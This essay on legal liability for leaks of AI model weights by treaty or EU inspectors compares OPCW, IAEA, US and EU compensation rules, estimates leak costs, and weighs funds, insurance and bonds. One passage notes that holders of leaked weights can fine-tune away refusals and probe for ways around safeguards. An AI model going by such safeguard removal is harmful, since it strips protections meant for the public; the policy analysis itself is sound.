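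Both articles apply in late 2026, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August. So far it has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

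In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter to the European Council urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. On 6 December *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month. There is no public sign that the Commission has yet used Article 92 to access a model, so apparently nobody has tested the confidentiality rules on model weights.

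Evaluators may soon spend much longer inside the companies. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams in the leading laboratories (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a workshop in January 2027 on giving independent evaluators employee-like access over an extended period. The suggested questions cover the evaluators' qualifications, what they may see and what they may publish. They don't cover who would pay if an evaluator leaked something, although the list is open to additions.

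### If an outside expert leaks

The Commission may need outside help with evaluations, given the size of its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Article 92 lets it appoint independent experts to carry them out. The July regulation binds these experts to Article 78 and to the modern version of the secrecy rule that the Court applied in *Adams*. That regulation has no clause on compensation, so a provider seeking it would have to rely on Article 340.

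It is uncertain whether an outside expert counts as one of the Union's "servants" under that article. An expert may be a university professor or a private testing company, not a member of the Commission's staff. The provider could cite a 1992 judgment, reproduced by Lexploria, about the European Investment Bank. The Court of Justice held that the Community could not escape liability by acting through a body authorised to act on its behalf. The argument is reasonable, since Article 92 experts also act on the Commission's behalf. But the bank was a public body set up by the treaty itself, and a court might not extend the ruling to a contractor.

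The provider would have a stronger claim if it could show that the Commission itself had been careless. Suppose a testing company keeps a model's weights on an unprotected server and a thief copies them. The Commission had to assess the company's security arrangements before appointing it. If the Commission skipped that check, or ignored a later warning, the provider could sue over the Commission's own breach without having to prove that the testing company was a servant. If the Commission had checked properly and an expert with a good record sold the weights for private profit, the claim against the Union would probably fail. The provider could still sue the expert, who is unlikely to have enough money to cover the loss.

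The regulation could make the leak harder to trace, because it lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This is sensible, because a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. But the provider might then have no record of an evaluator copying its weights. It could ask the court to apply the approach to proof in Franchet and Byk's case, since the Commission had ordered the logs off and should have kept its own records. The argument would be strong if the Commission had no records to show, but it would not help much if the provider's own employees could also have taken the weights.

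Other people may also see a provider's secrets. If the Commission moves to fine an AI company, that company's outside lawyers and technical experts can read documents in the file that came from its competitors, but they must not show the confidential parts to their client. If one of them did, the Union would have a good defence, because that person was working for the company. The Commission may also share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement, and Article 340 does not make the Union liable for a foreign regulator's staff.

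An authority in a member state might also leak information. The Court of Justice has held since *Francovich* (1991) that member states can owe damages to people harmed by their breaches of EU law, and national courts hear those claims. The OPCW's rules provide no equivalent remedy for a firm whose declaration leaks from a foreign ministry.

Providers can lose part of their compensation through their own mistakes, as Adams did. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can ask a company to identify its business secrets, and may treat material as not confidential if the company fails to do so. A provider that sent the Commission thousands of unmarked files would therefore weaken any later claim.

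### What a treaty body lacks

The Union's rule works because the Union cannot refuse to appear in court. Its member states accepted the Court of Justice's jurisdiction when they joined, and the European Commission is legally bound to obey the Court's judgments, including orders to pay. The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission, by contrast, can only recommend a payment. A claimant who wins against the Union still needs the Court's permission to seize its property, but the European Commission has a long record of obeying the Court.

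The Union can also afford to pay large awards of damages. Its annual budget is around 190 billion euros, so an award of 20 million would be about 0.01 per cent of it, compared with more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget. EU law obliges member states to fund the Union, so a government that dislikes a judgment cannot legally withhold its contribution in the way the US Senate threatened to withhold US funding from the OPCW.

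States setting up a new verification body could easily copy the wording of Article 340. Getting the United States and China to accept a court whose judgments bound them, and to promise money for awards of unknown size, would be much harder. The Union's members accepted its Court as part of a much larger bargain over trade and common laws. A treaty that dealt only with weapons or AI would offer governments less in return.

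The treaty could still let firms bring their own claims to binding arbitration, backed by a fund that members pay into before inspections start. Even if the fund were modest, this arrangement might serve a firm better than a promise of full compensation from a body that has no money.

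## What a leak of AI weights or training data would cost

The size of the compensation fund needed would depend on what a leak costs. In the Texas example, the stolen chemical process was worth $40 million. A leak of AI model weights could cost the developer far more, and could also hurt people who have no dealings with the developer.

### Three secrets compared

Someone who steals the description of a chemical process still needs a plant to use it. They have to buy reactors and raw materials, get permits and hire engineers to work out whatever the documents leave out, which may take years. A court can then order the plant to stop using the process, and although people will still know how it works, a factory is hard to hide.

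Weights are closer to a finished product. A thief can rent the chips needed to run the model and download the software for free, so he could be selling access within days. A court can order a website to delete its copy, but nobody can find every copy held on private disks. The developer may recognise its model by its characteristic answers or a hidden watermark, which helps to prove the theft but does not undo it.

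A thief who has only the training dataset would still need skilled engineers and possibly hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model that competes with the developer's. But he can misuse some of the data immediately, for example by using scans of identity documents for fraud or republishing licensed books. If the data includes people's faces or voices, those people can't change them as they would a leaked password.

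| | Chemical process | Model weights | Training dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief still needs | A plant, raw materials and engineers | Chips and standard software | A costly training run to build a model, but nothing more to misuse personal data |
| Can the owner get it back? | No, but a court may stop production | No, and private copies are hard to find | No, and some personal data cannot be changed |
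| Who else may suffer | The public, if the process helps to make weapons | The public, and people whose data the model has memorised | People in the data and rights holders |

The danger to the public comes from losing the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon, and can close the account of a customer who keeps trying. Anyone who has the weights can use the model without an account and train it a little further until it stops refusing, usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* is about models that developers publish deliberately, but a stolen model would have the same weaknesses. A leak adds little danger if a published model can already do the same things.

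A leak of weights can also expose part of the training data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites research showing that outsiders can extract training data from models in use. A thief with his own copy of the weights can attempt this for as long as he likes without the developer seeing.

A leaked dataset might reveal that the developer had trained on books without permission. The rights holders could then sue, and the developer might ask the verification body to cover the cost. A tribunal should probably refuse, because the developer would only be paying what it already owed.

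### The price of a set of weights

Suppose a developer spent 300 million dollars on the computing power to train a model, and the weights leak a year later. By then an equally capable model would cost much less to train, because algorithms and data have improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If prices for computing power stay the same, training an equally capable model would cost about 50 million dollars.

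They reached this figure by putting the results of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra computing power helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within three families from Meta, since each family used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed therefore falls each year by a factor of e raised to the power 0.297/0.168, which is about six.

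Ho and colleagues call these estimates "highly uncertain". Two of the Meta families imply a fourfold or fivefold fall, and the third implies a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of a threefold fall.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Replacement cost after one year | After two years |
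|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $300 million |
| Threefold | $100 million | $33 million |
| Sixfold | $50 million | $8 million |
| Fiftyfold | $6 million | $0.1 million |

The replacement cost also depends on who does the work. A leading developer knows the newest methods and might manage it for 50 million dollars, but a rival that lacks them might have to spend much more, or might fail.

Even the starting figure of 300 million would be hard for an outsider to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power used to train the company's Claude models. Most of those released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement.

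In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days under favourable conditions. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly 70 million dollars if a chip rents for 2.50 dollars an hour. The 300-million-dollar model in this example is therefore either bigger than most of the year's Claude models, or its developer paid more for its chips. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, cost even less. A note on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as putting its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

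A tribunal would therefore need the developer's own accounts. But AI companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors, according to IT之家, so a developer might have to disclose that information to be compensated for a leak.

The final training run is also only a small part of what a developer spends. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That money has to cover research, failed experiments and serving customers, as well as the runs that produce new models. A thief who takes one finished model benefits from the experiments without paying for them.

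### Why lost profit could be much larger

After a leak, the developer still has its weights, so replacement cost mostly measures what the thief saved. The developer loses the advantage of being the only one able to sell the model. A rival that paid nothing for training can charge little more than the cost of running the chips, so the developer has to cut its price or lose customers.

Suppose the leak halves the $1.9 billion profit the developer expected from the model over its next year on sale, a loss of $950 million. The developer also decides to train a new model of the same capability for $50 million, because people who hold the old weights can search them for ways around the safeguards of the version still on sale. Its claim totals $1 billion, roughly ten times the OPCW's annual budget, and only a twentieth of the claim is for replacing the model.

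The verification body's lawyers would have good arguments for a smaller sum. One is that the model would soon have lost its lead anyway. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the top score was rising by 0.55 units a year. This puts the tenth model less than five months behind the first. If rivals would have caught up in that time, the developer lost about 350 million dollars in profit rather than 950 million, and its claim falls to about 400 million.

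The lawyers could also point out that banks and hospitals are unlikely to buy access to a stolen model, and that the developer would have paid to train a successor anyway, so the leak only made it spend that money sooner. A tribunal might accept much of this, but the award could still be several times the OPCW's budget.

If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and uses them in secret, the developer may lose no customers, but the leak could still be a disaster for the developer's government. A calculation based on profit would value the loss at close to zero. It would also leave out any harm to the public or to people whose information is in the training data.

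### Leaks that have already happened

One early leak of AI models came through people who had permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the models kept spreading. Meta bore any loss and is not known to have recovered money from anyone. The loss may have been small, because Meta was not selling access to the models and published their successor openly that July.

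In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. The copy was compressed and watermarked, and Mensch said the model was old. He suggested that the user credit Mistral. Here too, the developer seems to have borne the loss. But Mistral chose its customer and could set the terms of access, whereas a developer under inspection might have no contract with the inspectors.

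The best-documented recent cases involve contractors that prepare training data. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that one of them, Scale AI, had kept confidential project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some of the files also contained workers' personal details.

The breach at Mercor in 2026 was more serious. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login details. Developers removed it within hours of discovering it, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed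 to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records.

It is unclear how much the AI companies lost. Nolan treats reports that the hackers obtained customers' datasets as unconfirmed. Even so, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The article suggests that the breach may have exposed how the companies train their models.

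The contractors' loss is easier to see. The breach exposed their biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and by late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). One of the suits covers more than 40,000 people, so paying each of them $1,000 would cost Mercor more than $40 million.

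Mercor lost work and faced lawsuits, and its contractors lost privacy. The reports from April mention no payment to the AI companies. People whose data leaked from a body with immunity could not bring class actions against it like those against Mercor.

### What inspectors would hold

Governments have not yet created a verification body for AI. Researchers have proposed several designs, which differ most in how much access people would have to the weights.

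*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies and cloud providers declare their weights, training data, usage data and code. Inspectors would not receive the files directly. The declarations would go through secure hardware that runs agreed tests and releases only the results. The paper also suggests using small computing clusters that both sides have checked and can guard physically. These clusters would let a lot of information in but very little out, so the weights might leave the developer's computers without any inspector being able to read them.

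Scher and colleagues propose tighter restrictions. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. A technical body could station inspectors in data centres, install cameras and have declared work rerun to check that a company had described it honestly. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The draft doesn't settle where the reruns would take place, which matters because whoever repeats a training run needs the data and code.

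The draft would let the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, share sensitive information with other governments that it invites into its discussions. An official in one of those governments could also leak it, much as an official in a foreign trade ministry could leak an OPCW declaration.

Inspectors may also have to see more over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that better chips and algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less hardware, so the amount of monitored computing power has to grow or be large from the start. Wider monitoring would probably give inspectors access to more companies' secrets.

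Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a system that would keep almost all data on site. Devices on the cables into and out of a data centre would record a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. An auditor could later select a piece of traffic and require the developer to send the original to a secure facility for checking. The developer could not substitute something harmless, because the fingerprint would not match. Only the selected data would leave the site, but the developer would have to keep the originals in case an auditor asked for them, and a thief could target that store.

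Some companies and politicians are considering giving people much closer access. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to require evaluators with employee-like access. A treaty could easily copy this arrangement, although these evaluators would not work for a treaty body.

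### Who answers for a leak under these proposals

The technical proposals cover preventing leaks in much more detail than responding to them. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could compromise sensitive information, and they suggest many safeguards. They also discuss six wider problems, including how to punish a state that breaks the rules and how to tell whether a government was behind a company's violation. None of the six is a leak by inspectors, and the paper has no section on immunity or compensation.

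Scher and colleagues acknowledge leaks as one of the drawbacks of their plan. But the article that creates the technical body gives its staff no immunity and does not specify whether the body is liable for leaks. The article on inspecting chips covers neither point. The stated purpose of the draft's dispute process is to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions" between states, not to compensate companies. The abstract of Cankaya and colleagues' paper does not mention breaches, immunity or compensation either, but this is less surprising because the paper presents a hardware design.

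In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that new regulation should not weaken existing liability and that AI companies should pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. He is writing about harm by the companies, but keeping ordinary liability would also leave a developer free to sue an evaluator who leaked its weights, unless a treaty gave the evaluator immunity.

Researchers can reasonably work first on whether verification is possible. If negotiators do the same, they may run out of time, as the OPCW's experts did in 1995.

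### How secure hardware limits the loss

These proposals rely mainly on Confidential Computing, a set of security features built into some chips. The developer and the inspectors first agree on a test program, and both can examine its code. Each side then supplies its data in encrypted form, and only that program, on that hardware, can decrypt it. The chip runs the test and signs the result, so the inspectors know nobody has changed it. This keeps the weights hidden from the inspectors and the inspectors' questions hidden from the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit organisation OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues.

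The protection comes largely from how little information gets out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up eight trillion bits. A test that ends in "pass" or "fail" releases one bit. A million such tests would give inspectors information equal to one eight-millionth of the file. Limiting the speed of a connection also helps. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to copy the weights, which gives guards time to notice.

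Checks on the developer's own site also limit the damage from any single failure. If a verification body kept the weights of five developers in one building and each developer could claim one billion dollars, a single break-in could cost five billion. A thief would have to break into five separate sites to do the same damage if each developer kept its own weights.

But the hardware is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of Confidential Computing, and they say the trusted clusters still have to be built. One side or the other may also distrust the chips' suppliers. A hidden flaw would be especially damaging because the developer would have relied on the chip instead of refusing access.

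Hardware also does little to protect secrets that a person can remember. No inspector can memorise a trillion numbers, but one who understands AI can remember a clever training method. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. A new method that good would save about 258 million dollars on a 300-million-dollar training run. Under their draft, inspectors would have to check that companies were not using new methods, so they would need to be able to recognise one.

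Employee-like access has the same weakness. An evaluator who spends six months inside a developer will learn which experiments failed and what the developer plans to try next. If a rival later makes the same choices, the developer may suspect the evaluator but will struggle to prove a leak, since its own employees also know these things and sometimes move to competitors.

Better security is still worth a lot of money. Suppose a verification body holding a copy of the weights has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in any year, and secure hardware cuts this to 0.2 per cent. If a leak would lead to a claim of one billion dollars, the average yearly loss falls from 20 million dollars to 2 million. An insurer might cover that risk, but it would need enough money to pay the whole billion if the leak happened in the first year.

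## Who would pay for an AI leak

Suppose an inspector from an AI verification body visits a developer in March 2030 and copies the weights of its best model. Three weeks later, anyone can download the weights online. The developer claims $1 billion, of which $950 million is for lost profit and $50 million is for training a replacement. An investigation finds that the inspector, who has $500,000 in savings, acted on his own.

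How much the developer recovers depends on which existing legal model the AI treaty has copied. For simplicity, this comparison assumes that any court that decides the amount awards the full claim. In practice, a court might award closer to 400 million, because rivals would soon have caught up anyway.

### The same leak under four sets of rules

Under the OPCW's rules, the head of the verification body would investigate and could dismiss the inspector. The developer's government could go to a commission, which can only recommend payment. The liability exclusion would block a claim against the body. If the head of the body waived the inspector's immunity, the developer could sue him but would collect at most 500,000 dollars.

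The IAEA's rules would let the developer's government demand binding arbitration. Because the inspector acted privately, the government would have to show that the body had failed to take every precaution, for instance that it had left him alone with the machine that held the weights. The tribunal could then award the full billion. But a body with the OPCW's finances could pay only a small part of it, so the developer would probably bear most of the loss.

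In the United States, the developer could sue its own government, but Congress would first have to pass an AI version of the existing Act, which the U.S. Code limits to acts connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The developer would give a year's notice and then claim for a taking. American courts usually compensate an owner for the value of what it lost and not for expenses that follow, so the court might leave out the 50 million for a replacement model. The existing Act also lets American firms sue foreigners who receive, transmit or use stolen property, so an AI version might let the developer sue a foreign website that hosted the weights.

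If the inspection body worked like the European Union, the developer could sue it directly. The inspector's private theft probably would not count as the body's own act, so the developer would have to prove a serious failure of supervision. If the developer succeeded, the body's budget could cover the whole award; otherwise, the developer could claim only against the inspector.

| Model | Who investigates | Who can claim | Who pays | Loss left with the developer |
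|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | The head of the body | The developer, against the inspector only | The inspector | At least $999.5 million |
| IAEA | The body, under rules its board has approved | The developer's government | The body, if it was careless | Over $900 million, unless member states contribute |
| United States | The body, then an American court | The developer, against its own government | The US Treasury | About $50 million, plus legal costs |
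| European Union | An anti-fraud office, then the Union's court | The developer, against the organisation | The organisation, if it was at fault | Little if the developer proves fault, otherwise almost everything |

### If outsiders break in

Now suppose the inspector is innocent, and hackers steal the weights from the verification body's server through a flaw its staff had known about for months.

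This improves the developer's legal position under the OPCW's rules, because the liability exclusion probably covers only leaks by staff. It may not make compensation more likely, though. The developer's government would have a good claim under general international law but no court to take it to, and the developer would no longer have an inspector to sue.

The IAEA's rules suit this case best. Ignoring a known flaw is an obvious failure to take precautions, and the body could not argue that a dishonest employee had acted for himself. Finding the money for compensation would still be a problem.

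The American model works less well when hackers cause the leak than when a dishonest inspector does. Hackers are not officials of the body, so a takings claim looks weak. The developer would have to rely on the torts clause, which covers omissions by staff, and prove negligence without a shift in the burden of proof.

In the European Union, the result would depend on the flaw. A court might well find that leaving a known flaw open for months was a serious breach, but it would be much less likely to find one if the attackers had used a method nobody had seen before.

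### If nobody can identify the culprit

The weights might also appear online without any sign of who took them. The verification body would point out that hundreds of the developer's own employees had access to the same model.

Under the OPCW's rules, the developer would get nothing, because the head of the inspection body cannot waive immunity before establishing who was responsible. Under the IAEA's rules, the government would have to prove that the leak came from the inspection body. Iran would have faced the same difficulty over its centrifuge plans.

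The American and European rules on proof are more helpful. In an American court, the fact that the weights appeared three weeks after an inspection would help the developer shift the burden of proof to the government. The EU's court could do as it did in Franchet and Byk and hold the uncertainty against a body that produced no evidence.

A developer could make the source of a leak easier to prove by putting a hidden mark in the copy it gives to the inspectors. If the leaked file carries that mark, the leak came from the inspectors' copy, even if nobody knows who took it. The developer would have to show that it had not kept a marked copy, perhaps by having a neutral witness watch the handover. A skilled thief might remove the mark by training the model a little further. If the weights never leave the developer's site, there is no separate copy to mark, and both sides have to rely on records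 of who used the machines.

### What a verification body could afford

*Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) sets out what the OPCW had at the end of 2024. At a recent exchange rate, the developer's billion dollars is about 912 million euros.

| OPCW finances, 2024 | Amount | The claim is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Approved annual budget | €80.5 million | 11 |
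| Net assets | €62.7 million | 15 |
| Cash in all funds | €54.1 million | 17 |
| Working Capital Fund, a reserve for cash shortages | €8.1 million | 112 |

Even these amounts overstate what the OPCW could pay. Its assets include a laboratory, inspection equipment and software that it needs for its work. More than half of the cash is in trust funds, which governments pay into for particular purposes such as missions in Syria. The Working Capital Fund would cover the organisation's running costs for less than two months.

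That leaves 11.6 million euros in the General Fund, which pays for salaries and inspections. If the OPCW handed over all of this and the Working Capital Fund, the developer would receive about 22 million dollars, or 2 per cent of its claim.

The insurance listed among the OPCW's staff costs covers illness, death and disability, so it would not compensate a firm whose secret had leaked. The OPCW's accounts list contingent liabilities (debts that may or may not fall due) of 50,000 euros for claims under review, and the organisation also faced other claims that it could not yet estimate.

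The OPCW's Director-General can authorise ex gratia payments, which the organisation makes without accepting a legal duty to pay. The OPCW could therefore pay a firm this way after a leak, but its ex gratia payments came to only 18,223 euros in 2023, and it made none in 2024.

The OPCW also cannot easily save for a large claim. Surpluses go back to the member states unless the Conference decides otherwise. The Conference has sometimes used them to set up special funds, including one for cybersecurity, and it could start a compensation fund the same way. But the surplus for 2023 was 3.4 million euros, and at that rate the OPCW would need more than 260 years to collect a billion dollars.

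The OPCW's finances have since worsened. Deutsch reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) that the organisation was missing a quarter of its 83-million-euro budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. The OPCW would struggle to pay even a 5-million-euro award in these circumstances.

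### Sending the bill to the members

The verification body could ask its members for the money instead. If it divided the cost by the United Nations scale, a state assessed at the highest rate, 22 per cent, would owe 220 million dollars for this leak, and a state at the lowest rate, 0.001 per cent, 10,000 dollars.

For comparison, 22 per cent of the OPCW's assessed contributions for 2024 was about 18 million dollars, so the levy would cost the largest payer as much as twelve years of ordinary dues. The United States did not pay its OPCW dues in full in 2026, and Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the country has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Congress seems very unlikely to vote 220 million dollars to compensate a Chinese AI company.

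If the state assessed at 22 per cent refused and the others covered its share, a state assessed at 10 per cent would owe 128 million dollars instead of 100 million. That would give it a reason to refuse as well. Ten contributors accounted for about 70 per cent of the OPCW's revenue in 2024, so a few refusals could make a levy fail.

The 1972 Space Liability Convention has a stricter rule for international organisations that launch satellites and accept its terms. A state that suffers damage must claim from the organisation first. If the organisation does not pay an agreed or determined sum within six months, the claimant can demand all of it from any member that is a party to the Convention. Under the same rule for AI, the United States could demand a billion dollars from France and leave France to collect from the other members. This would make payment much more likely but also give France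 a strong reason not to join.

### What the Soviet Union paid Canada

The Space Liability Convention also covers claims between states, and one such claim led to a payment. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Under the Convention, a state that launches a satellite is liable for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault, so Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless.

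According to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, the search and clean-up cost nearly 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed only 6,041,174.70, leaving out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway, and it asked for no interest. Negotiations began almost a year after it filed the claim and took three sessions in 1980.

In a protocol signed with Canada in April 1981, more than three years after the crash, the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million Canadian dollars "in full and final settlement" (Government of Canada, 1981). The settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability. Canada received half of what it had claimed and about a fifth of what the operation had cost.

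Canada's claim was unusually strong because the satellite's origin was clear, the rule did not require fault, and most of the loss was money Canada had already spent. A government claiming for leaked weights might have to prove where they came from and then argue over profits the developer had never earned, so it would probably recover a smaller share than Canada did.

### The developer's state pays first

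The American approach gives the developer a defendant that can pay. The US government spends about seven trillion dollars a year, so a billion dollars is a little over an hour's spending. But if the government recovers nothing from the verification body, the body has no financial reason to improve its security.

A national court can order the developer to produce its accounts and access records, which makes a false claim risky. But the court cannot easily obtain the verification body's records, so proving the source of a leak would remain difficult. A government might also favour its own firm, because it has less reason to question the firm's figures if it expects other states to reimburse it.

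Congress accepted this arrangement for chemical inspections in 1998. For AI, the cost would be much more concentrated, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. That may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since those two governments would probably write the treaty and each would mainly be insuring its own firms.

### A shared fund

Liability for nuclear accidents is the best precedent for a fund. The *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) from WNTI, a nuclear transport industry body, traces a series of treaties that began with the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. The treaties harmonise national laws and settle which country's courts should hear a case when damage crosses a border. The operator of a nuclear plant is liable whether or not it was at fault, and must have insurance or other financial security up to a limit.

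The 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation adds public money from its member states when the first layer of compensation is not enough. Governments contribute after a nuclear accident instead of paying into a fund in advance. They share roughly nine-tenths of the cost according to their reactor capacity and the rest according to the United Nations scale of assessments. The IAEA says nuclear compensation schemes generally aim to provide prompt and meaningful funds without "protracted litigation".

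An AI fund could use computing power in place of reactor capacity. Suppose the fund needed 500 million dollars, with 450 million divided according to each country's share of monitored computing power and 50 million according to its United Nations rate. A country with 60 per cent of the computing power and a United Nations rate of 22 per cent would pay 270 million plus 11 million, or 281 million dollars. A country with no AI data centres and a rate of 1 per cent would pay 500,000 dollars. This seems fairer than a levy on the United Nations scale alone, because most of the cost would fall on the countries whose firms the fund protects.

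Applying the nuclear rule on operators to AI would also make proof easier. The verification body would be responsible for any leak from a copy in its custody, whether an inspector or a hacker stole it, so the developer would only have to show which copy had leaked. If the weights stayed on the developer's own site, the developer would bear the loss. The verification body would therefore have a financial reason not to take copies away.

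A shared fund gives claimants a reason to exaggerate their losses, since most of the money comes from other countries. To counter this, each developer could declare the value of its model before an inspection and pay an annual fee in proportion. At 0.2 per cent, a developer that declared a value of one billion dollars would pay 2 million a year. The fee would discourage developers from overstating the value, and they would have a reason not to understate it because that would reduce their compensation.

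The nuclear treaties are a poor guide to valuing a trade secret. The UK Government's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) lists death, injury and property damage first in its definition of damage, and the law of the competent court determines how far economic losses count. A leaked model may cause a huge economic loss without any physical damage, so an AI treaty would need its own definition of damage.

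A fund may also be too small. Suttenberg (2016) considers an accident that leaves Germany with an expensive clean-up and a claim against France. The cost would probably exceed both the plant operator's insurance and its assets. Suttenberg thinks Germany should win a claim against the French government for the rest, but only after years of complicated proceedings.

### Insurance

An insurer could cover the rare but very large loss from a leak in return for a yearly premium. If a billion-dollar leak had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the premium would be nearly a quarter of the OPCW's budget, before the insurer's own costs and profit. Secure hardware that cut the risk to 0.2 per cent would reduce the premium to about 2 per cent of the budget.

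This difference would be a good incentive, because a finance committee could see what poor security was costing. The OPCW estimated that it needed 6 million euros for the remaining security work around its main building, which had an intrusion in 2021. It had committed 4 million by the end of 2024. A lower insurance premium might have helped justify the rest.

Because insurers would be paying, they would examine claims closely and should catch most false ones. They would also contest honest claims when the source of the leak was uncertain. Cyber policies often exclude some attacks by governments, yet a foreign intelligence service is one of the most likely thieves of a leading model. Insurers would also need to know how often verification bodies leak secrets and how much damage results, but neither can be determined from the OPCW's published totals.

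Governments would probably find a fixed premium easier to accept than an unlimited levy. But insurers may not offer a billion dollars of cover to a new organisation with no record. A policy for 100 million dollars, backed by a fund or a government, looks more realistic.

### A capped duty on the organisation

The treaty could make the verification body liable up to a limit, such as a tenth of its annual budget. For an organisation the size of the OPCW that would be about 8 million euros, less than 1 per cent of the developer's claim. The main benefit would be that its managers would lose something if they were careless.

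Even capped liability would give the head of the body a financial reason not to find a breach, so someone outside it would have to investigate and decide where the leak came from. False claims would be a smaller problem, since few developers would invent a leak and damage their own reputation for 8 million euros. Member states could also accept a cap more easily than full liability because they would know in advance the most each leak could cost them.

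### A bond from states that nominate inspectors

Each government that nominates an inspector could post a bond, which it would forfeit if the inspector leaked a secret. With 200 inspectors and a $5 million bond for each, governments would tie up $1 billion, but a leak by one inspector would make only $5 million available for compensation. If the treaty pooled the bonds, a single leak could use up all of them, and governments would be paying for leaks by inspectors they had not nominated.

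A bond would encourage governments to vet their candidates carefully. It would also encourage them to keep control of inspectors who are supposed to be independent, and to obstruct any investigation that might find one of them guilty. A hostile government might frame an inspector so that his country would lose its deposit. Poorer states could not afford to nominate anyone, so the inspectors would come mostly from rich ones.

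A bond seems the worst of these methods. It would pay nothing after a break-in, or if nobody could identify the culprit. The American Act is more cautious, since it lets the United States sue an inspector's home state only if he acted at that state's direction or behest.

### Combining the methods

The other methods are more useful together than separately. Suppose the treaty leaves the first 100 million dollars of the loss with the developer and makes the verification body pay 10 million. The developer's government pays the remaining 890 million and recovers 500 million from the shared fund. If that government is the one that must contribute 281 million of this, its final cost is 671 million dollars, and the other members pay 219 million.

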